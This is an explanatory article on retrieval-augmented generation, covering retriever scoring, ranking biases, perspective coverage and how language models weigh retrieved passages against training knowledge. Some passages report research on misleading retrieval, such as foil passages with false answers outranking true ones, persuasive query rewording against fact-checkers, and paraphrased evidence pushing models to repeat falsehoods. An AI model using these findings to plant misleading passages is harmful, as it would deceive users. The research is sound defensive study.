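# How retrieval-augmented generation handles conflicting or framed source text

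## What happens to a source passage between the search index and the answer?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique for answering questions with a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A search system first looks through a collection of documents for short extracts, or passages, that resemble the question. Software then places the best matches in the model's prompt beside the question, and the model writes an answer. The model's context is the text it receives with the question. Its training knowledge is what it could state without any passage. Most papers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

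Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted a model whose knowledge people could inspect and revise, so they gave it a searchable copy of Wikipedia that an engineer can replace when facts change, without retraining the model. The idea of combining a search engine with a reading model is older, and the term is now used more loosely. In *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain that early systems trained the search step and the language model to work together, whereas "RAG" today mostly means putting retrieved text into the prompt of an existing model that wasn't trained to use it.

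### From document to prompt

The search step works on pieces of documents. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built the retriever that Lewis and colleagues later used. They split English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 non-overlapping passages of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each. Because the cuts ignore sentence boundaries, a claim and the sentence that qualifies it can end up in different passages. Overlapping passages lower that risk. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, slid a window of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) over each web page in steps of 256 and kept the window that best matched the question.

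Next, a neural network called an encoder turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Karpukhin and colleagues used 768 numbers per passage. A second encoder does the same for the question, and training pushes the two encoders to put a question close to the passages that answer it. A search model of this type, called a dense retriever, can match a question to a passage that uses different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* when the useful passage says "villain", a match that a keyword search would probably miss.

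Closeness needs a formula. The simplest is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. For a question embedding q and a passage embedding p, each of n numbers:

dot(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Cosine similarity divides this by the lengths of the two embeddings, so that only their direction counts:

cos(q, p) = dot(q, p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖), where ‖q‖ = √(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²)

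Retrievers use either the dot product or cosine similarity to compare question and passage embeddings, as *Dense Hierarchical Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021) notes. The two measures are equal for embeddings of length 1, but otherwise they can rank passages differently. For example, suppose a question and one passage both have the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and a second passage has the embedding (2, 1). The dot product gives the first passage 1.0 and the second 2.0, so the second ranks higher. Cosine similarity gives them 1.0 and about 0.89, so the first ranks higher.

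The passage embeddings are computed in advance. When a question arrives, the system only has to embed it and run a fast search for the k passages with the highest scores, the "top k". Karpukhin and colleagues intended k to be 20 to 100, while Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 or 10.

It matters a good deal what the retriever learned to treat as close. For each training question q, Karpukhin and colleagues supplied one relevant passage p⁺ and several irrelevant ones p⁻, and adjusted the encoders to make this quantity small:

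loss = −log [ exp(dot(q, p⁺)) / ( exp(dot(q, p⁺)) + Σ exp(dot(q, p⁻)) ) ]

The loss falls when the relevant passage scores high and the others score low. For three of their five question sets, nobody had marked which passage was relevant, so they took the highest-ranked keyword match that contained the known answer. A "relevant" passage in those sets is roughly one that contains the words of the question and the answer, whether or not it gives good grounds for the answer.

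Many systems then add a reranker, which the original RAG system did not have. *PROD* (2022) describes the usual kind, a cross-encoder, which takes the question and one passage as a single text and scores the pair. It can compare the two in finer detail than separately computed embeddings allow. But its scores can't be computed until the question is known, which makes it too slow to run over millions of passages, so developers apply it only to the retriever's shortlist.

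What remains is to get the passages into the language model, the generator. Lewis and colleagues "simply concatenate" the question and a passage, that is, they join them end to end. They did this for one passage at a time, however, and combined the results afterwards. In their RAG-Sequence model, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a weighted sum over the top k passages z:

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

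P(z | x) is the retriever's score for the passage, converted to a probability, and P(y | x, z) is the generator's probability for the answer given that passage alone. A variant, RAG-Token, computes the weighted sum separately for each token, so one answer can draw on several passages. The cruder method now in common use puts all k passages into one prompt, one after another, normally without the retriever's scores. This removes the formula that set each passage's weight in the 2020 design, so if two passages contradict each other, the outcome depends on whatever tendencies the model acquired in training.

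### Repeated searches

Current search assistants run this sequence more than once. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the basic design "static retrieval" because it fetches the most similar passages once and then writes. The system it describes plans a search, looks at the results and searches again. Anthropic gives outside developers a similar tool that lets Claude decide when to search and search several times within one request. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation recommends a reasoning model such as GPT-6 Astra for questions that need several sources, because such a model can refine its searches as it reads.

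Google describes a related method, "query fan-out", in which the model writes several queries and the search engine runs them at the same time. If a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the queries might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", which are unlikely to return the same pages. So in these systems, unlike in the basic pipeline, the model has some influence over which side of a dispute it reads. Each round still ends with fetched text in the context.

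### What the pipeline leaves out

The basic pipeline does not record whether a passage is true, sincere, well sourced, or independent of the other passages. The embedding represents what the text is about and, to some degree, how it is worded, and the score measures how well the passage matches the question. Nothing in either formula distinguishes an independent study from a rewritten press release about someone else's study, or a joke from an earnest answer. The generator has to infer all of this from the text.

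Developers can add a source label, which is text identifying who published or said a passage. Anthropic's standard format for search results requires a web address or other identifier and a title, followed by the content. Wan and colleagues left out the address, the date and the page headings in their experiments, so their models received only the paragraph. A label is also just text, and a web address is informative only if the model has learned what sort of publisher it belongs to.

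Large search engines are a partial exception because they do a good deal of sorting before the language model receives anything. Google's AI answers draw on its ordinary ranking and quality systems, and other systems block spam. This sorting applies to whole pages, and a well-ranked page can still contain a false sentence. Ranking can also favour worse sources. People who tested early versions of Anthropic's research system noticed that it consistently picked content farms, sites that mass-produce articles to rank well in search, over academic PDFs and personal blogs that were more authoritative but ranked lower. Anthropic responded by adding guidance about source quality to the prompts, which leaves the judgement to the model.

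### Conflict, framing, social proof and modality

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between two pieces of information a model could use to answer a question. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, distinguish two kinds that directly concern RAG. In a context-memory conflict, a passage contradicts the model's training knowledge. In an inter-context conflict, passages contradict each other. *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023) calls these "internal" and "external" conflicts, respectively. Xu and colleagues add a third category, in which a model answers the same question differently when the user rephrases it, but this can happen without any passage.

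A search step is usually added because the world has changed since the model was trained, so conflicts between retrieved passages and training knowledge are expected. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists updated information as a prevalent cause of such conflicts. In these cases the passage is right and the model is out of date. Misinformation can also cause a conflict, when a false passage contradicts correct training knowledge. Both cases look the same in the pipeline. A passage that contradicts one model may also agree with another, since different models have learned different things.

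*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts contradictions among passages into six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. Only some of these types require one passage to be wrong. Two passages with different population figures for a city may both have been correct when written, and the best answer would give both figures with their dates. Other conflicts are implicit and become apparent only after several steps of reasoning.

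Passages that agree on the facts can still present them differently. Framing is the choice of wording, emphasis and tone used to present a claim. For example, "nine minutes sooner" and "a remarkable nine minutes sooner" report the same measurement with different framing. Social proof is the suggestion that a claim is right, or a product good, because many people accept it. Modality is the degree of certainty a text gives a claim, as in "is", "may be" or "is reportedly", and a hedge is a word or phrase that lowers that certainty.

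A good system should treat these three kinds of wording differently. Removing "remarkable" loses no information, but removing "may" turns a claim that a treatment might work into a claim that it does, and removing "reportedly" hides that the writer has the information second-hand. Social proof is harder to classify. Widespread belief is itself a fact, and occasionally weak evidence, but usually nobody has counted the believers, and they may all have heard the claim from the same source.

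### Five passages about chamomile tea

To illustrate the differences, suppose someone asks a search assistant, "Does chamomile tea before bed help adults fall asleep sooner?" The collection contains the five passages below, which describe made-up trials and come with no publisher or date.

| Name | Text of the passage |
|---|---|
| Plain | In a trial of 120 adults, those who drank chamomile tea before bed fell asleep nine minutes sooner than those who drank hot water. |
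| Hedged | In a trial of 120 adults, chamomile tea before bed may have helped people fall asleep sooner than hot water did, possibly by about nine minutes. |
| Crowd | Millions already know that chamomile tea helps you sleep. In a trial of 120 adults, those who drank it before bed fell asleep nine minutes sooner than those who drank hot water. |
| Copy | The same words as the plain passage, on a different website. |
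| Contrary | In a trial of 140 adults, those who drank chamomile tea before bed fell asleep no sooner than those who drank hot water. |

A passage's stance is the answer it supports. Four of these passages support "yes" and one supports "no".

A careful human reader would learn from the plain passage that one trial of modest size found a small benefit, and would want to know who ran it and whether the difference could be chance. The hedged passage appears to describe the same trial, so it adds no second finding, but it does give a reason for caution. Its author may have seen a wide margin of error that the plain passage omits, or may hedge everything, and one sentence is not enough to tell. The reader would disregard the millions in the crowd passage, since nobody counted them and they did not take part in the trial. That leaves the same finding as the plain passage, and perhaps a suspicion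 that somebody is trying to sell tea. The copy adds nothing once the reader notices that it is a copy. The contrary passage provides the only other evidence in the collection, a separate and slightly larger trial that found no benefit.

Four of the five passages support the tea, but all four report the same trial, and the fifth reports a different one. A fair answer would be that two small trials disagree and any effect is probably modest. If the model's training data included claims about chamomile, those are another input, and they will contradict either the fifth passage or the other four.

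The 2020 formula shows how counting by passages can affect an answer. Suppose the generator gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when it has the plain passage and 0.1 when it has the contrary one, and the retriever weights them equally. The combined probability of "yes" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The copy's embedding is identical to the plain passage's (unless the system puts a different page title in front of it), so adding it with the same weight raises the probability to (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.63. With the crowd passage at 0.9 and the hedged one at 0.7, all five weighted equally, "yes" reaches 0.70, although the evidence for it still comes from only two trials. These figures assume that the contrary passage reaches the model. With k set to 3, the model would receive only three of the five passages, and without a reranker the retriever's scores alone would determine whether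 the contrary passage was among them.

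## Which passages does similarity search pick when sources disagree?

A language model can compare only the passages it receives, so the search step partly determines how the model resolves a dispute. Embedding similarity mostly reflects topic and wording, which passages on opposite sides of a dispute tend to share. Their ranking then depends largely on features that have little to do with evidence, such as length, sentence order and spelling.

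### Why a claim and its denial score alike

Encoders learn what a word means from the words around it. "Effective" and "ineffective" appear in similar sentences, beside the same drugs and diseases, so their representations end up close together. Adding "not" to a sentence changes even less, since every other word stays the same. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that an encoder called MPNet placed "Global warming is real" closer to "Global warming is a hoax" (cosine similarity 0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78).

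Keeping denials close to the claims they deny can help when the question is neutral. Someone who asks whether chamomile tea helps people sleep should get passages on both sides, and an encoder that placed denials far away might hide the dissent. The problem is clearer when the query itself contains a negation, as in a search for teas that do not contain caffeine. The NevIR benchmark tests this with two passages and two contrasting queries, where each passage is the right result for one query. A retriever gets credit only if it ranks the passages correctly for both queries, so random guessing scores 25%. MPNet scored 8.1%. An encoder that mostly ignores negation would be expected to score below chance, because it ranks the same passage first for both queries and so gets only one right.

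Truong and colleagues tried to fix this by retraining MPNet on contrasting examples. They had GPT-3.5 write four negated versions (using "not", words such as "nobody", prefixes such as "un-", and antonyms) and two hedged versions of about 31,000 ordinary sentences. They then trained the model to make the hedged versions more similar to the original sentence and the negated ones less similar, using the same kind of loss that trains dense retrievers. The NevIR score rose to 40.6%, and the similarity between the global warming claim and the hoax sentence fell to 0.39.

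The retraining made ordinary search worse, lowering the score on a standard collection of retrieval tests from 43.1 to 35.8. The negated examples seem to have caused the loss. On a smaller set of tests, retraining on them alone cut the retrieval score from 48.5 to 30.9, while retraining on hedged examples alone left it at 48.8 and barely improved the NevIR score. A developer who wants a retriever that responds to "not" may therefore have to accept one that is worse at finding the right topic.

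The retraining also didn't teach the encoder to separate hedged claims from flat ones. It treated "I will probably go to school" as a near match for "I will go to school". This is sensible if the aim is to distinguish both from "I will not go to school", but nothing in the retraining would make the encoder rank a cautious passage differently from an overconfident one on the same subject.

The missing distinction is still in the text. When Truong and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general language model, the query and both passages in one prompt and asked which passage was more relevant, it scored 74.0% on NevIR without retraining. A reranker also compares texts side by side, but it can't recover a passage that the retriever left off the shortlist.

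### Short, early and literal matches

If stance has little effect on the score, other factors must decide how passages on the same topic rank. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested several possible factors one at a time. They started from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). A template turned each triple into a question ("Where was Albert Einstein educated?") with the object as its answer. They kept a fact only if a single sentence in the article, which they called the evidence sentence, stated it in full. They could then move or replace that sentence, or change the text around it, to make two passages that differed in one respect.

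Each test used 250 such pairs. For every pair they subtracted one passage's retrieval score from the other's, and then computed a paired t-statistic over the differences:

t = average difference / standard error of the difference

The table gives the general pattern across six dense retrievers. The statistic measures how consistently one version beats the other, not how many places a passage would lose in a real ranking. A value beyond about 1.97 in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance.

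| What varies | Version with the higher score | Version with the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Evidence sentence at the start | Evidence sentence at the end |
| Literal match | Name in the same form as in the question | A longer form of the same name |
| Brevity | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence followed by other sentences from the article |
| Repetition | Evidence sentence and two more sentences that name the subject | Evidence sentence and two that do not |
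| Answer | Opening sentence that contains the answer | Opening sentence that names the subject but lacks the answer |

Position, literal match and brevity had the strongest effects, and repetition had a weaker one. In the literal-match test, for instance, the t-statistic was 14.4 for Contriever, a common retriever, and 16.6 for Dragon+, a newer one. The presence of the answer should matter most, but it often had a smaller effect than these other features. A version of Contriever trained without labelled questions scored passages that lacked the answer higher than passages that contained it.

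The brevity effect probably comes from the embedding, which represents the whole passage as one list of numbers. Each unrelated sentence therefore dilutes the part that answers the question. This puts careful writing at a disadvantage. A paragraph that describes the participants, the dose and the comparison before the result gives its answer late and among other details, whereas a press release tends to open with the finding and the product's name.

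Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the effects. One test question was who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. One passage gave the game's name twice and said that it received mixed reviews, but did not mention a publisher. The other contained the correct sentence, which names Ubisoft, between two copies of the same four sentences about a Nigerian town. A retriever was correct if it gave the higher score to the passage with the answer. Over 250 pairs, the six dense retrievers were correct between 0.4% and 2.4% of the time. ColBERT, a slower design that stores an embedding for every token, was correct 7.6% of the time, and the much larger ReasonIR-8B was correct 8.0% of the time.

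The passage with the answer in this test was an extreme case, since a real passage rarely consists of eight irrelevant sentences and one useful one. The same six retrievers do reasonably well on ordinary questions, where all but the Contriever version trained without labelled data found 68% to 75% of the relevant passages within their top ten. The test shows that these features can outweigh the answer when they all favour the same passage, but not how often that happens in a normal collection.

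To test the effect on final answers, Fayyaz and colleagues added a sentence with a false answer to the foil, so that it named Electronic Arts as the publisher. Five of the six dense retrievers scored this passage above the one with the true answer in every pair, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of pairs. The researchers then gave two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, one passage at a time. With the passage that held the true answer, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of questions correctly and GPT-4o mini 88.0%, despite the unrelated text in it. With the original foil, accuracy was close to that with no passage, and with the foil containing the false answer it was 34% lower than with no passage. So the language models could usually find the right answer among unrelated text, but the retrievers would nearly always have given them the passage with the false answer.

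### Answers the retriever already expects

Developers usually build a retriever's encoder from a language model, so the encoder contains information from that model's training. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) asked whether this information affects the ranking. For a question about Mukul Roy's country of citizenship, they compared two one-sentence passages, "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Both address the question equally well and differ only in the answer.

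For each pair they measured how strongly the retriever's underlying model expected one answer over the other. They fed it a prompt u with the answer missing, such as "Mukul Roy is a citizen of", and computed

x = log p(India | u) − log p(Bulgaria | u)

where p is the probability the model gives to each word as the continuation. A large x means that the model strongly expects "India". No search takes place in this step, so x can serve as an independent predictor of the ranking.

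They tested eight retrievers on 1,000 pairs each, all with x above zero. A retriever that responded only to the person and the relation would rank the passage with the expected answer first about half the time. That passage came first in 62.5% of pairs for DPR, the 2020 retriever by Karpukhin and colleagues, and in 94.6% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much larger and more recent model. In the half of the pairs with larger x, the figures were 68.0% and 99.0%. The correlation between x and the difference in retrieval scores was positive for all eight retrievers, ranging from 0.21 to 0.52.

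Favouring passages that match what the model expects helps users when the facts are settled and well known. Mukul Roy is Indian, so a retriever should rank a false sentence about Bulgaria lower. But people have the least need to search for such facts. The same tendency works against passages that report a recent change, or that support a less famous answer when several are correct. Avigad and colleagues tested the case of several correct answers on ordinary passages from a large collection, using questions from a dataset called QAMPARI. For every retriever, passages supporting an answer the model expected ranked higher on average than passages supporting other correct answers to the same question.

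A harder test paired a passage that contained the expected answer but didn't address the question with one that answered the question differently. For a question about Mukul Roy's citizenship, the first said that he died in India and the second that he has citizenship in Bulgaria. The retrievers ranked the irrelevant passage first in 36.6% (DPR) to 65.0% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) of pairs, where the ideal is 0%. These percentages are less reliable than the earlier ones because they depend on the sentences substituted to make passages irrelevant. For questions about where something is located, one substitute said that its headquarters were there, which comes close to answering the question. Qwen3-Embedding-8B's rate ranged from 0% for questions about diplomatic relations to 100% for questions about what kind of thing something is.

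Avigad and colleagues kept only single-token answers and pairs where the model already favoured the standard answer, so the rates do not describe factual questions in general. They expect the effect to grow as the underlying models learn more. The largest model did have the highest rates in both tests, but the retrievers were also trained differently.

The retriever may be out of date in the same way as the language model. If it ranks the passage with the newer answer below several with the older one, the language model may receive only the older answer, which will seem to confirm what it already learned.

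### How often the results cover both sides

Retrieval results on factual questions with one answer are a poor guide to results on contested questions. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, collected about 3,200 questions from opinion surveys and debate sources, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, each with a list of perspectives, usually one for and one against. A question counted as covered only if the top five passages together expressed every perspective on its list. They used a small language model to check which perspectives each passage expressed, and its labels matched human labels 87.6% of the time, about as often as a second person's did.

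The best result was 39.5%, from the large encoder NV-Embed-v2 searching Sphere, a snapshot of the web with 906 million passages. Contriever reached 30.6% on the same collection. On Wikipedia alone, which is much smaller and aims at a neutral tone, the best result was 17.9%. Relevance was less of a problem, as the top-ranked passage from NV-Embed-v2 on Sphere expressed at least one of the listed perspectives 71% of the time.

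Most of the missing views were in the collection, but the retrievers ranked them too low to make the top five. When Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from each of the other retrievers, the combined set covered 89% of the questions on Sphere.

When the top five passages contained only one side of a two-sided question, it was usually the side that answered "yes". Phrasing the query as a statement for one side, such as "ChatGPT will do more harm than good", shifted the results towards passages that agreed with it, and the opposite statement shifted them back. A person who types an opinion into a search assistant can therefore get passages that support it even if the language model treats every passage fairly.

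An obvious remedy is to penalise passages that resemble those already chosen. Chen and Choi tested a standard method for this, maximal marginal relevance. It picks passages one at a time, and each time takes the passage D with the largest value of

λ × sim(D, question) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity between D and any passage already chosen)

The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value puts more weight on variety. Tuning λ for each retriever and collection on a separate set of questions nearly always gave 0.95 or 0.99, values that change the ranking only slightly.

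The similarity penalty improved coverage in four of the eight combinations of retriever and collection and reduced it in the other four. The gains were modest. For Contriever on Sphere, coverage rose from 30.6% to 33.6%. In all eight combinations, a smaller share of passages expressed any listed perspective. Chen and Choi suggest that two passages can be dissimilar without taking different sides. Embeddings also place a claim near its denial, so the penalty can count against a passage that contradicts one already chosen almost as much as against one that repeats it.

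Changing the query worked slightly better. GPT-4 wrote several perspectives on each question, the retriever searched for each one separately, and the system took the top result from each search in turn. This resembles Google's query fan-out, except that each query expresses a position. Coverage rose in six of the eight combinations, including from 30.6% to 33.7% for Contriever on Sphere, but it fell from 26.4% to 24.8% for Contriever on Google results. The method uses the fact that results tend to agree with the query, so a query against the tea should retrieve passages against it. Its success depends on whether GPT-4 generates the right positions.

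The wording of a query can also keep a search from finding the evidence. Automated fact-checkers use the claim they are checking as the query, and Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, tested how persuasive rewording of the claim affects the search. They measured recall at 5, the share of the needed evidence that appears in the first five results, on two sets of claims with evidence in Wikipedia. With BM25, a standard keyword search, persuasive rewording lowered recall by an average of 0.174 on one set and 0.159 on the other. With Contriever, it lowered recall by an average of 0.080 and 0.121.

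The averages combine kinds of wording that had very different effects. Vague language, which replaces specific names and numbers with general terms, lowered Contriever's recall by 0.42 and 0.45 on the two sets. Slogans came next, lowering it by 0.23 and 0.32. Appeals to popularity lowered it by only 0.01 and 0.08, emotionally loaded words by about 0.02 on both sets, and appeals to authority by almost nothing on one set and 0.05 on the other. Persuasive tone therefore seems to reduce recall only slightly as long as the query keeps its specific terms. The persuasive wording in these experiments was in the query, so the results do not show whether a persuasive passage would itself rank higher or lower.

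### A top-3 cut on the chamomile passages

The five chamomile passages show how small a difference in score can remove one side of a dispute. Suppose the retriever gives them the following similarities to the question "Does chamomile tea before bed help adults fall asleep sooner?" The numbers are made up, but their order is plausible because the crowd passage opens with a near restatement of the question and the contrary passage uses nearly the same words as the plain one.

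| Passage | Similarity to the question | In the top 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.86 | Yes |
| Plain | 0.85 | Yes |
| Copy | 0.85 | Yes |
| Contrary | 0.83 | No |
| Hedged | 0.80 | No |

With k set to 3, the language model receives three passages that say the tea works, all about the same trial. The passage about the only other trial is excluded because its similarity score is 0.02 too low, and the hedged passage is excluded too. Under the 2020 formula and the probabilities assumed earlier, "yes" gets a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.70 when the model receives all five passages. Even a model that weighed evidence perfectly would do no better, because its context contains no sign of disagreement.

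Reranking for variety may not help, because it can still place an exact duplicate above the only independent evidence. Suppose the similarity to the crowd passage is 0.93 for the plain passage and its copy and 0.90 for the contrary and hedged passages, and the contrary passage has a similarity of 0.95 to the plain one. With λ at 0.95, the crowd and plain passages still take the first two places. The copy then takes third place with a score of 0.95 × 0.85 − 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.758, ahead of the contrary passage at 0.95 × 0.83 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.741.

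With λ at 0.5, the contrary passage moves up to second place, scoring 0.5 × 0.83 − 0.5 × 0.90 = −0.035 against −0.040 for the plain passage. In a large collection, however, a λ this low would also promote passages that differ only because they are about something else. Deleting exact duplicates before the cut would also let the contrary passage in, at least until another website published a slightly reworded copy of the plain passage. A second search for "chamomile tea does not help people fall asleep" would probably rank the contrary passage higher, and if it came first, taking the top result from each search would give the model both trials.

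## When a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, which one prevails?

Recent language models usually follow a single plausible passage, even when it contradicts an answer they get right without it. They follow it less often when the passage is absurd or when they learned the fact well. Whether this is good behaviour depends on how much weight the passage deserves, so judging the experimental results requires a standard for that.

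### A standard for changing an answer

Some researchers count an answer as right when it follows the passage, and others when it keeps to the model's training knowledge. Neither rule works in general, since the passage may be a correction or a hoax. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, favours neither side. For a claim H and passages E₁ to Eₙ, it can be written as:

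log [ P(H | E₁…Eₙ) / P(not H | E₁…Eₙ) ] = log [ P(H) / P(not H) ] + Σ log [ P(Eᵢ | H) / P(Eᵢ | not H) ]

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, which here come from training knowledge. Each term in the sum is the log-likelihood ratio of one passage, which measures how much more likely the passage would be to exist if the claim H were true than if it were false. The terms add up as long as the passages are independent given whether H is true.

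Suppose a model's training knowledge gives a 10% chance that chamomile tea helps people fall asleep sooner. The odds are 1 to 9, and their natural logarithm is −2.20. The plain chamomile passage reports a trial that found a benefit. If such a report is four times as likely when the tea works as when it doesn't, it adds ln 4 = 1.39, for a total of −0.81, or a probability of 31%. A rational reader would be less sure that the tea doesn't help but would still answer "probably not". If the report were 20 times as likely, the probability would be 69% and the answer would change. The copy of the plain passage adds nothing because it isn't independent. The contrary passage, if it is a quarter as likely when the tea works as when it doesn't, would cancel the plain one and return the probability to 10%.

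Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of an ordinary web page, so the formula can't show whether a model was right to change a particular answer. But it does predict how answers should vary across many questions. A strong prior should take more evidence to overturn than a weak one, evenly matched passages should leave the prior unchanged, and rewording the evidence should have no effect.

### Why the early experiments disagreed

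Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by editing passages. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer, wherever it appeared, with another name of the same type. A passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 now named Taiwan. They then counted how often the model gave the original answer (pₒ) or the substitute (pₛ), and computed the memorization ratio:

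M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

The study used versions of T5, a Google language model, trained to answer questions from one retrieved passage. After training on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, T5 rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. The remaining answers matched neither. On questions from the training set or similar to those in it, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion.

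Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, made the same kind of edit and found almost no reliance on memory. Their main model, Fusion-in-Decoder, is also built on T5 but reads up to 100 passages together. When they changed the answer in every passage, the memorization ratio on Natural Questions was 3.6%, compared with 27% in the earlier study.

The difference seems to come from how often the retrieved passages contained the answer during training. A single passage contained it for only about half of the questions, so a model trained that way learned that its passage was often useless. With 100 passages, the answer was present 89% of the time, and the model learned to copy it. A model that Chen and colleagues trained with 100 passages and then tested with one had a ratio of 1.5%, which suggests that the number of passages at test time mattered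 little. Longpre and colleagues had also found that training T5 on worse search results made it rely more on memory.

The model's memory also mattered when the passages disagreed. Chen and colleagues replaced the answer with a substitute in a random half of the passages that mentioned it. On Natural Questions, the model then gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On a trivia set, the figures were 59% and 15%. This is roughly what the log-odds standard implies for evenly matched evidence. But the model's probability for the original answer fell in only half of the Natural Questions cases, although the contrary passages should have lowered it every time.

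Neither study tested how a model responds to a false passage that reads well. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, pointed out that swapping names produces incoherent text, such as a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there. Models mostly ignored such passages. This was reasonable by the log-odds standard, because the sentence looks more like an error than evidence about capitals. Longpre and colleagues had acknowledged a similar problem with their most nonsensical edits, which replaced a date or number with a name. On familiar questions, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time.

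So Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write a complete passage supporting each false answer. They kept only questions on which the tested model's own answer was stable, and had it choose between that answer, the opposing one and "uncertain". On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure people and things, the results differed greatly from those with swapped names. When both passages opposed the model's answer, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. With one passage on each side, it was 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4.

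Xie and colleagues call the second result confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with what one already believes. By the log-odds standard, it doesn't look like that bias. Two equally strong opposing passages cancel, so a reader should keep the prior answer. A model with firm knowledge would then score close to 100%, so ChatGPT's 43% looks too low.

But ChatGPT's knowledge of these subjects was unreliable. Without passages, it answered 44.6% of the PopQA questions correctly and 44.4% incorrectly, and declined the rest. A model that is wrong about as often as it is right should adopt the answer in a coherent passage when nothing contradicts it. It also makes sense that GPT-4 kept its own answer about 80% of the time on questions about the most popular subjects, which presumably appeared more often in its training data. The effect of passage order is harder to justify. PaLM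 2, a Google model, had a ratio of 38.6% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 72.2% when it came second.

### Memory strength and evidence style

If prior confidence matters this much, experiments should measure it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, did so by asking each model the same question in seven different phrasings, without passages. Another language model grouped the answers that agreed. If group i contains Nᵢ of the n = 7 answers, the memory strength of the question is

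S = Σ (Nᵢ / n) × log (Nᵢ / n)

The score is negative entropy, which measures how concentrated the answers are. Seven matching answers give 0, the maximum. Five answers of one kind and two of another give −0.60, and seven different answers give −1.95. The score measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that repeats the same mistake seven times also scores 0.

Li and colleagues then gave each model short evidence for a false answer, to rule out the possibility that a model ignored a passage only because it was long and hard to follow. "Direct" evidence was one sentence, such as a statement that season 4 of the TV series *Chicago Fire* has 15 episodes when the model had learned 23. They repeated this sentence two or three times, or added one or two paraphrases. "Indirect" evidence made the same claim with further details, such as the title and release date of the first episode. As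 in the previous study, the model chose between the answer it had learned, the one in the evidence and "uncertain".

All six models kept their remembered answer more often when memory strength was high, as the standard requires. The effect of wording was much harder to justify. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of Natural Questions cases in which each kept its remembered answer. The last row uses a slightly smaller set of questions.

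| Evidence for the false answer | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Claude 3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct sentence | 50.0 | 19.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 26.4 |
| The same sentence three times | 17.3 | 22.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 11.8 |
| The sentence and two paraphrases | 11.3 | 9.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 9.4 |
| Three sentences with added details | 39.9 | 13.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 |

Restating one sentence in two other ways cut the rate at which GPT-4 stuck with its memorized answer from 50% to 11%. The paraphrases added no new source or information, so they should have counted as almost no additional evidence. Adding details, which a reader could at least check, had a much smaller effect. Li and colleagues present paraphrasing as a way to make models more receptive to retrieved text, but someone could also use it to make a model repeat a falsehood.

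How often a model keeps its own answer doesn't depend in any simple way on its size or knowledge. Llama 3.2 3B had the weakest memory of the six models but kept its own answer more often than every model except GPT-4. Claude 3.5 had strong memory but almost never kept its own answer. When one direct sentence contradicted its memory, it followed the sentence 56% of the time and chose "uncertain" 42% of the time. "Uncertain" is a reasonable choice when a firm memory meets a contradiction of about equal weight, but the memorization ratio excludes such answers.

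### What newer experiments find

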